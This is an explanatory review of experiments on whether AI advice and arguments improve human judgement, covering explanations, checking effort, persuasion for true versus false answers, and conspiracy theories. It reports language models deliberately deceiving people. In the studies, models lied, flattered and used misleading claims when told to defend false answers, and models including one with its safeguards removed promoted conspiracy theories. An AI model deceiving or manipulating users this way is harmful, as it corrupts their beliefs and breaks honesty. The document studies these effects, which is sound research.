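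The gain with Llama is surprising because a machine that is right 39% of the time would have lowered accuracy on the quiz and barely raised it on Shaw and Nave's puzzles. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone.

One likely reason is that the models were not assigned a side to defend. People could ask for a formula or question a single step, and a wrong answer can still contain useful working. How researchers test a model alone may also matter, because a model that fails a question may solve it when asked differently.

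Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. The contrast suggests that being able to ask questions helps, although the tasks and AI systems differed too. Asking questions isn't enough if the machine is trying to mislead, since Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could question Claude and still lost 15 points when it argued for the wrong answer.

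### Would the machine do better alone?

Even when a machine makes people more accurate, they might do better by letting it answer for them. People working with a machine are more accurate than the machine alone only if the wrong answers they correct outnumber the right answers they reject.

On the first quiz, people got 55.1% of questions right when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 82.4% when it argued for the right one. If those rates stayed the same however often Claude was right, people with Claude would be more accurate than people alone when Claude was right more than 55% of the time, and more accurate than Claude alone when it was right less than about 76% of the time. By the same calculation, the combination would beat both the person and the machine when DeepSeek was right 68% to 78% of the time, and when GPT-4o was right 36% to 52% of the time on the puzzles.

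If Claude were right 90% of the time, quiz takers would be right about 80% of the time, which is about 10 points more accurate than people working alone but 10 points less accurate than Claude. The models in these experiments date from 2024. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so they are more likely to be too accurate for people to improve on.

Reviews of many experiments also find that people usually do better with AI than alone, but not as well as the better of the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (both figures are Hedges' g).

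The result depended on which was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
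| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built a version of their analysis that covers generative AI and updates itself as new studies appear. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and obtained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the results combine accuracy with other measures, such as speed and creative quality.

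There are exceptions to this average. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o alone was much more accurate than people alone, and people with GPT-4o were more accurate still. Bansal and colleagues had also reported that people with AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for the particular questions in that study, the result held for judging the sentiment of reviews but not for logical reasoning.

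People in many experiments may also have had too little chance to learn how to use the machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Results were better in studies that gave this feedback, though this evidence is tentative.

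People also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, when the AI disagreed with someone and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The researchers compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The second person gave the same answer as the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right, but also 53% of the time when it was wrong. In all ten data sets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 points on average, because the AI was usually right.

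The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it works poorly when people can't do the task themselves. In further comparisons where the AI explained its answers, advice did better on only one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right just 51% of the time.

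## Is it the argument that moves people, or only the answer?

Someone who adopts a machine's answer may be responding to the answer itself, to the presence of reasons, or to the quality of those reasons. In the canoe puzzle, for example, "that's how floating works" sounds like a reason for answering "down" but gives the reader nothing to check.

Researchers can separate the effects of the answer, the presence of reasons, and the quality of those reasons by removing the reasons, giving empty ones, or comparing good reasons with bad ones. Their experiments suggest that a bare answer is somewhat persuasive and that adding reasons usually makes it more so, even when the answer is wrong. The quality of the reasons seems to matter most when people can check them easily.

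### One line or a conversation

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half of the 420 students discussed their items with GPT-4.5, and the others saw only an answer. On the last item, where the machine always contradicted a right answer, students began with an average confidence of 95%. Conversation persuaded 42% of the students who discussed the item, compared with 17% of those who saw only the answer.

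By the chance formula in the first section, only about 3% of such confident students would have switched anyway, so one unexplained line overturned a fair number of correct answers. Similarly, *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites earlier research as showing that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations even without an explanation.

We can't credit all of the other 25 points to reasons. A conversation also takes longer, and it lets the machine flatter people and answer their objections. The researchers also called the bare answer a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put some students off, but described the conversation partner only as "an advisor".

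The first four items can be used to compare true and false answers. The table covers only students who never learned the correct answers, and only items on which the machine disagreed with the student.

| What the student got | Persuasion rate, true answer | Persuasion rate, false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare answer | 25% | 32% |

The true answers had no advantage when they were suggested without a conversation, so their advantage seems to come from something in the conversations rather than from simply looking more plausible once someone suggested them.

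The sourdough puzzle, where the false answer is that the jar was half full on day 5, shows how that could happen. A student who sees only "day 5" has nothing to object to, but once the machine has to defend that answer, the student can ask what happened on day 6, when a half-full jar would have doubled to full. This position is so hard to defend that GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time, despite its instructions.

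Conversation made false answers 16 points more persuasive than they were as bare answers, but it made true answers 56 points more persuasive. If half the students are right at first and the machine is equally likely to take the true or the false side, then by the first section's formula, conversations at these rates would raise accuracy by about 8 points, and bare answers would lower it by about 2.

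Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance. Each student also received either only true answers or only false ones on these four items, so the impression they formed of the adviser may have affected their responses to later items. On the first item, conversation persuaded 65% of students when the answer was true and 59% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the last item, students whose adviser had always been truthful were no easier to persuade than the others, which counts against this explanation.

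### Empty and unhelpful reasons

In 1978 the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz introduced "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but no content. Asking to skip a queue "because I need to go first" would be an example. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they found that people notice when a reason is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one, especially if granting the request is a small inconvenience. They proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

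AI explanations usually have some content, but they can still fail to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the study that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

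For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same style. So people read a carefully written argument whether the AI was right or wrong.

Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with one. But explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

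For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found something similar with explanations from a language model. They asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. One profile described a 17-year-old student who studied 5 to 10 hours a week and had never failed a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

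None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Much of the increase seems to have been on wrong predictions, although the researchers had not planned to examine this. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

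Explanations sometimes raise accuracy. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations. But a table in the paper by Bansal and colleagues shows that people working alone on this task were right 46% of the time, and the AI 75%. When the AI is so much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its reasons.

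### Reasons for false answers

These explanations were mostly sincere attempts to support whatever answer the AI had given. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested deliberately misleading ones. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

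One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". To support it, GPT-3 described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Giving a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, about 70% of the combined effect came from the label.

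The bare answer had a relatively smaller effect in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where it accounted for a little over a third of the switching beyond chance. This is unsurprising, since those students had a whole conversation with the machine and started out almost certain of their own answer, whereas someone reading an unfamiliar headline has much less basis for doubting a label.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this analysis, and the difference may partly arise because people who already lean towards the truth can shift their ratings further away from it than towards it.

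People did notice some bad reasons. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without making the label true. When GPT-3 defended a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. (The researchers call this an increase in one sentence, but the coefficient is negative and their conclusion describes a decrease.) Readers could tell whether a reason supported the label but not whether the reason was true, and a model can always invent a fact that supports the label.

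These figures are for headlines, and the trivia questions may be less reliable. The paper's example of a true statement is that a plane's black box is black, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so anyone persuaded by the explanation labeled deceptive became more accurate.

A machine's arguments can also affect people's judgement about everyday life, which they know far better than unfamiliar headlines. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two collections of common-sense problems. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for the correct answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and one against it (many people share a bedroom),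 and did the same for a wrong answer. People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

| Questions | Answer | No argument | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Correct | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Social situations | Wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| General common sense | Correct | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| General common sense | Wrong | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

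Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible, cutting the gap between them from nearly 2 points to about 1. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, so the pattern may have arisen because the new raters used the ends of the scale less. That can't explain all of it, because arguments against the wrong answers pushed those answers' low ratings even lower. These questions also don't strictly test reasoning, since their answers are only more or less plausible.

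An older experiment also found that arguments make wrong common-sense answers more convincing, but its evidence is weaker. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked three models to defend the second-best answers to 500 questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating of these answers from 2.96 to 3.53, while the other two models' explanations raised it by 0.1 or less. But the three groups' average ratings of the same answers already ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 before anyone read an explanation, a larger difference than any of the gains.

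### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the machine's answer. On this view, an explanation can describe exactly how the machine reached its answer and still be useless to someone deciding whether to accept it.

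Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and the machine answers "yes". With only this answer, they must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the machine also draws the route, they can check it by following the line once to see whether it crosses a wall. They don't have to search for the route, which might mean exploring dozens of dead ends.

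Now suppose the question is whether a film review is positive. The machine answers "yes" and highlights a phrase about how the special effects wowed the reviewer. The phrase is praise, but the reviewer later complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find that out, and by then they can answer the question without the machine.

The difference can be put as a simple calculation. Let S be the effort of solving a problem, C the effort of checking the machine's explanation, and p the chance that the explanation is correct. Someone who checks first always spends C, and has to solve the problem as well if the explanation turns out to be wrong. On average they spend

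C + (1 − p) × S

which is less than S when

C < p × S

If the maze takes 60 seconds to solve and 10 to check, and the machine is right 80% of the time, checking first takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds on average. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people took about 17 seconds to judge a review, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Checking would therefore have to take less than about 14 seconds to save time, but a proper check means reading the review.

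People can also accept the answer without checking it, which takes no effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh this against solving the problem themselves or checking the answer, and often just accept it when both are hard. They tested this on 731 people in five studies with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. For some people it also highlighted a route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

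On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could see the route. Seeing the route made no clear difference on the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. Other studies in the series found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, for example when it was a highlighted route instead of a written list like "left, up, right, up". They also accepted fewer when a correct answer earned them more money.

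Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people with the AI also did better without the explanations. The results seem to fit the account almost too well, and the fit depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement, made after the results were known, of which explanations allowed checking.

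Their judgement of the logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues shows how difficult this can be. They class the arguments for those questions as not allowing checking, although logic ought to be easy to verify. This may be because the questions are long. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that when a problem comes with a passage of text, reading the explanation can take about as much effort as working out the answer. By contrast, the argument in the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick reduces the problem to two cases that anyone can check in a few seconds, which may be why Trouche, Sander and Mercier found such a clear advantage for correct arguments.

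How easily people can check an answer also depends on the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, even though highlighting failed with the film review. But if a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a route to one exit reveals little about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would solve this problem, but people would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

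### Errors that checking can miss

The mazes made the AI's mistakes unusually easy to find, because a wrong route always crossed a wall. A deceptive machine would try to hide its mistakes, and it can often do this by leaving something out. The argument that the pool's level goes up leaves out the canoe, so someone could check each premise, find nothing wrong, and still reach the wrong answer.

Even an obvious error in an explanation does not prove that the answer is wrong. If the suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, there may be another route that doesn't. Someone who finds the error still has to solve the maze, and may reject a correct answer if they don't.

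Developers can train models to give arguments that are easier to check, as a later section describes. Another approach is to have people do some of the reasoning themselves. Danry and colleagues cite *Don't just tell me, ask me* (2023), by Danry and three co-authors, which found that people judged logic better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal explanations. For the canoe puzzle, such a system might ask how much water the hull must push aside to hold up a 10-kilogram rock. Working that out is the main step in the argument for "down".

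A misleading machine could also use questions, such as "Does the rock take up any room in the water while it is in the canoe?" The correct answer is "no", which leads directly to the wrong conclusion.

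## Does a machine persuade better when it argues for the truth?

Machines persuade people somewhat more often when they argue for the truth, mainly because people who are confident in a correct answer are hard to mislead. People who are unsure of their answer follow true and false arguments about equally often. Language models are also about as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, unless their instructions or built-in safeguards restrict them to accurate claims.

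### Allowing for room to improve

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, all three persuaders were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, after adjusting for how many answers people got right alone. People working alone got about 70% of answers right, so false arguments could lower accuracy by about 70 percentage points, while true ones could raise it by only about 30. The table therefore shows each gain in accuracy as a share of the answers people got wrong alone, and each loss as a share of those they got right. Before this adjustment, Claude's false arguments changed accuracy slightly more than its true ones.

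| Persuader | Errors corrected by true arguments | Right answers spoiled by false arguments | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% | 19 |
| Human | 26% | 11% | 15 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34% | 23% | 10 |

Liu and colleagues list this problem among their study's limitations and suggest using questions that about half of people can answer correctly without help, so that true arguments could raise accuracy by as much as false ones could lower it.

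The percentages in the table are net figures. A true argument may have made some suspicious people abandon a right answer, which would cancel out some of the corrections. Quiz takers did not answer before the conversation, so nobody can count the two kinds of change separately.

A more serious difficulty is that people may hold wrong answers less firmly than right ones. One quiz question asked whether the author of *1984* was Orwell or Orchard, and most people who chose Orwell presumably knew the answer. Someone choosing between Port Vila and Port Alba as the capital of Vanuatu is more likely guessing.

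Suppose that people know the answer to 40% of the questions and guess on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so accuracy is 70%, as in the quiz. Suppose also that arguments, true or false, never move people who know the answer but persuade 41% of the guessers who had picked the other side. True arguments then correct 41% of wrong answers. False arguments reverse 41% of correct guesses, but correct guesses make up only 30 of every 70 right answers, so about 18% of all right answers are reversed.

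Claude's false arguments did slightly better than that, so the whole gap in Claude's row of the table could arise even if nobody found true arguments more convincing than false ones. To rule this out, researchers have to compare people who are equally sure of a right answer and a wrong one.

### Confident people who are right

Jones and colleagues recorded people's confidence before each conversation, which made this comparison possible. They pooled 677 conversations from their four experiments in which a language model disagreed with the person. To prevent the model's reputation from affecting the result, they used only each person's first conversation, when the model had no track record, and final conversations in which the model was randomly assigned whether to defend the truth.

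The models won 81% of these conversations when they defended the true answer and 71% when they defended the false one. The gap depended heavily on people's initial confidence. The table shows the persuasion rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts.

| Initial confidence | Person wrong, model argues for the truth | Person right, model argues for the falsehood | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
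| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 |

Confidence made people less likely to give up their answer, and this effect was much larger for right answers than for wrong ones. The people in each row reported the same confidence, so the difference can't simply be because wrong answers feel more like guesses. People who are confidently right probably also have better reasons. For example, someone who is sure that the sourdough jar was half full on day 9 can usually explain why and test the model's argument against that reason. People who are sure that the pool's level rises also have a reason, but it fails once they read the model's point about the canoe.

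The pooled analysis has weaknesses. Jones and colleagues had not planned it, and the questions people are confidently right about tend to differ from the ones they are confidently wrong about. The truth advantage also varied a lot between questions, and was negative on a few. One of these was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, where the correct answer is "yes" but "no" was easier to defend.

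In the first two experiments, students were unsure about the final question: their initial confidence averaged 21% and 23%. In the first, the model won 76% of final conversations when it defended the truth and 82% when it defended a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The second experiment also showed no advantage for the truth on the final question, but the model won about 89% of those conversations, which left little room for a difference to appear.

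These results matter because people mostly consult a machine about things they are unsure of. Participants in the four experiments reported at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

The models' tactics, which another language model labeled in each conversation, may help explain why true arguments did not persuade better. Models used calculations and scientific principles more often when they defended true answers. They made false statements in 94% of conversations when they defended false answers, compared with 7% when they defended true ones. Flattery and misleading statements reliably predicted whether the person would be persuaded, but calculations and principles did not. This doesn't prove that flattery works, because a model may compliment people who are already changing their minds, but flattery in the model's first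 message also predicted success.

### When the model gives up

Part of the truth advantage comes from models conceding when they defend false answers. When a model disagreed with someone and conceded, it won 8% of the time, compared with 71% when it held its position. Models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth.

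A concession by the model doesn't always mean that the listener reasoned well. In about a fifth of cases, the model conceded in its first message. In 14 of the 119 concessions, it corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer it was supposed to defend.

Jones and colleagues repeated their pooled analysis without the 12 conversations that ended in a concession. The overall advantage fell slightly, to 81% against 73%, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.053). The effect of confidence was, if anything, stronger. Excluding these conversations may understate the truth advantage, because someone who forces a model to concede probably understands the question well enough to have resisted anyway.

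Concessions may become rarer as models get better at following instructions. GPT-5 never conceded in its 702 conversations in the fourth experiment. By then, the researchers had dropped the six questions on which models conceded most often, including the sourdough puzzle. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a falsehood.

### People compared with GPT-5

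In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. Researchers gave human persuaders the same instructions as the model, including which side to defend. On the final question, listeners started out about 90% confident, and the persuader always disagreed with them.

| Persuader | Persuasion rate, true answer | Persuasion rate, false answer | Gap in points |
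|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 |

The evidence for the human gap is strong (p = 0.001), while the evidence for GPT-5's is weaker (p = 0.06). The difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.27), so these results don't show that arguing for the truth helps human persuaders more than it helps machines. The quiz by Liu and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because after the adjustment for room, Claude's gap was slightly larger than the human one in points but smaller as a ratio.

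GPT-5 was more persuasive overall in the experiment, possibly in part because of its greater knowledge. When people defended true answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person explained the behaviour of a balloon in an accelerating car by saying that helium makes it "defy gravity". Listeners who accepted such an argument gave more accurate answers but believed a false explanation.

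### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The largest direct comparison of true and false persuasion concerns beliefs that people can't test by reasoning. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and the person rated it again.

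Only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75 could take part. In the first experiment, the average initial rating was 55, so belief could rise by an average of 45 points or fall by 55. Raw increases and decreases are therefore much easier to compare here than in the quiz.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, people talked to one of several newer models. The table shows the average change in belief and, for conversations in which the models argued for a theory, the share of their supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated as false. It leaves out GPT-5.2, a model from the fourth experiment that mostly declined to promote the theories.

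| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, the small differences between arguing for and against could easily be due to chance. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but not consistently toward the truth. More lying did not go with more persuasion either, since Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and Grok but raised belief the most.

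A truth advantage is less likely for conspiracy beliefs than for reasoning problems. Arguments about conspiracies usually depend on reported facts, such as what a document contains or what a witness saw, and people can't verify these by thinking during a five-minute conversation. The experiments also selected people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among such people, even on questions with demonstrable answers.

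Arguing for a theory also nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood, because the fact-checker classed 91% of the chosen theories as false and only 2% as true. If people find it more exciting to hear that a conspiracy is real, that would help the false side and could hide an advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, people did rate the model that promoted theories as more informative and its arguments as stronger. A better test would include more true conspiracies, such as tobacco companies' efforts to hide the dangers of smoking, which appeared in the second quiz by Liu and colleagues.

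### Large changes and public posts

Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, although the averages didn't show this. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The pattern was similar in the fourth experiment. The limits of the scale may explain some of the difference, because someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. But the average person started only slightly above the midpoint, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

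The asymmetry was much clearer when Costello and colleagues asked about sharing. In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish each. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing post rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance.

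Even people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side showed this asymmetry. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. But people may know only that promoting conspiracy theories looks bad, without recognising which argument is true. If so, the advantage would disappear for a true theory that sounds disreputable. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

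### Corrections, instructions and refusals

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had probably misled them, and participants had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately and included an admission of deception, which people rarely get in ordinary life.

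Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Some of the reduction came from the model not arguing for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to. In those conversations, belief fell by 14 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had only 64% of the standard model's effect. The researchers compared people recruited for separate experiments, so differences between the groups could explain part of the reduction.

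Accurate claims can still mislead. In the second experiment, arguments for a theory raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can choose facts that sound suspicious and leave out the context that explains them.

GPT-5.2 went further than the accuracy instruction, even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief fell by 14 points. The truth's large advantage among GPT-5.2's users came from the model's behaviour rather than from people's ability to recognise a better argument.

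### Truth or the model's own view

In most of these comparisons, a model that defends the truth is usually also defending its own answer, a confound that Jones and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiments. Liu and colleagues even supplied the correct answer in the instructions for every question except the forecasts. This confound could create an apparent truth advantage when models concede or refuse to argue for positions they disagree with. Such behavior favors the correct answer only when the model's own view is right, and a model that was wrong about a question might abandon the correct answer in the same way.

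Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue better for their own views in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept 145 on which every model answered consistently when the question was reworded. The models then argued for and against their own views before a judge, which was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some trials two models debated each other, and in others, known as consultancy, a single model tried to persuade the judge, who could ask it questions.

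All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the argument against that model's view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something it doesn't believe may take a model more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying can for people.

A simpler explanation may be that the judge already agreed with the models. Language models often share opinions, so a model arguing for its own view may also be arguing for the judge's. The judge chose the same answer to a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, even though the models and their arguments changed. This suggests that its own opinion mattered a great deal. Because the questions had no correct answers and none of the judges were human, the experiment can't show how much a model's own view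 contributes to the truth's advantage with people.

To separate the two, an experiment would need persuaders who are wrong as well as persuaders who are right, and would have to assign both groups to both sides. Let T be the effect of defending the truth on the persuasion rate, and V the effect of defending one's own view. If the effects simply add up, then

truth advantage when the persuader's view is right = T + V

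truth advantage when the persuader's view is wrong = T − V

If the first advantage were 20 points and the second 4, T would be 12 points and V would be 8. If the first advantage were still 20 points but models were persuasive only because they were defending their own views, the second would be −20 points.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues includes these comparisons for human persuaders, who answered every question themselves before learning which side to defend. The table gives their persuasion rates on the final question.

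| Persuader's own initial answer | Defending the true answer | Defending the false answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 26% | 30 |
| Wrong | 74% | 43% | 31 |

The gaps are almost equal, so T is about 30 points and V is about zero. Jones and colleagues emphasise that people did worst when they had to defend an answer they had thought was false, and suggest that they may find deliberate deception difficult. But persuaders who had been wrong did better on both sides, so listeners may simply have been easier to persuade on the questions those persuaders got wrong. All of these estimates are rough because there were only 123 of these conversations, or about 30 for each percentage in the table.

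The same test is harder to run with a language model, because the questions it gets wrong are usually harder than the ones it gets right. Researchers could avoid this by training two copies of a model to give opposite answers to the same question. One copy would answer "up" to the canoe puzzle and the other "down", and each would then argue for both answers with different people. Researchers would have to train the copies only on the answers, since training them on arguments too would give each copy extra practice on one side. They would also need to record listeners' answers and confidence beforehand, to compare people who were equally sure.

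## Can people learn when to distrust a machine that argues well?

People's *calibration*, the match between how much they rely on an adviser and how often that adviser is right, depends largely on feedback. When people learn the correct answer after each question, they soon become warier of a machine that has been wrong. Without this feedback, they mostly keep following the machine, except on subjects where they know enough to catch its mistakes.

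### Four right answers or four wrong ones

In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the adviser was right in all, half or none of its first four conversations with each student, then contradicted the student in a fifth. Students received feedback in the first experiment but not in the second. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded them in the fifth conversation of each experiment.

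| Adviser's record | Persuasion rate with feedback | Persuasion rate without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the adviser that had never been right persuaded far fewer students than the one that had always been right (p = 0.005). The adviser that had been right half the time came in between, but the groups were too small to separate it clearly from the other two. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

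These results leave some doubt because the team ran the two experiments at different times. Students were also unsure about the last question, and nearly everyone without feedback gave in, so the adviser's record could make little difference. The third experiment dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, and the adviser finished by disputing a right answer that the student held confidently, either in conversation or by giving only a bare answer.

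| What the student got | Persuasion rate, adviser always right before | Persuasion rate, adviser never right before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Again, the record mattered only with feedback, since the 10-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. Bare answers show a similar pattern, which suggests that students were mostly learning how often the source was right, rather than developing a special trust in it because they had talked to it.

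Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. After four confirmed right answers, the adviser talked 67% of students out of a correct belief, compared with 38% of students who had heard four true arguments without learning that they were true. A good record protects people only if it reliably predicts whether the next answer is right. Someone who has checked a machine on easy questions may therefore be more likely to believe it when it gets a hard one wrong.

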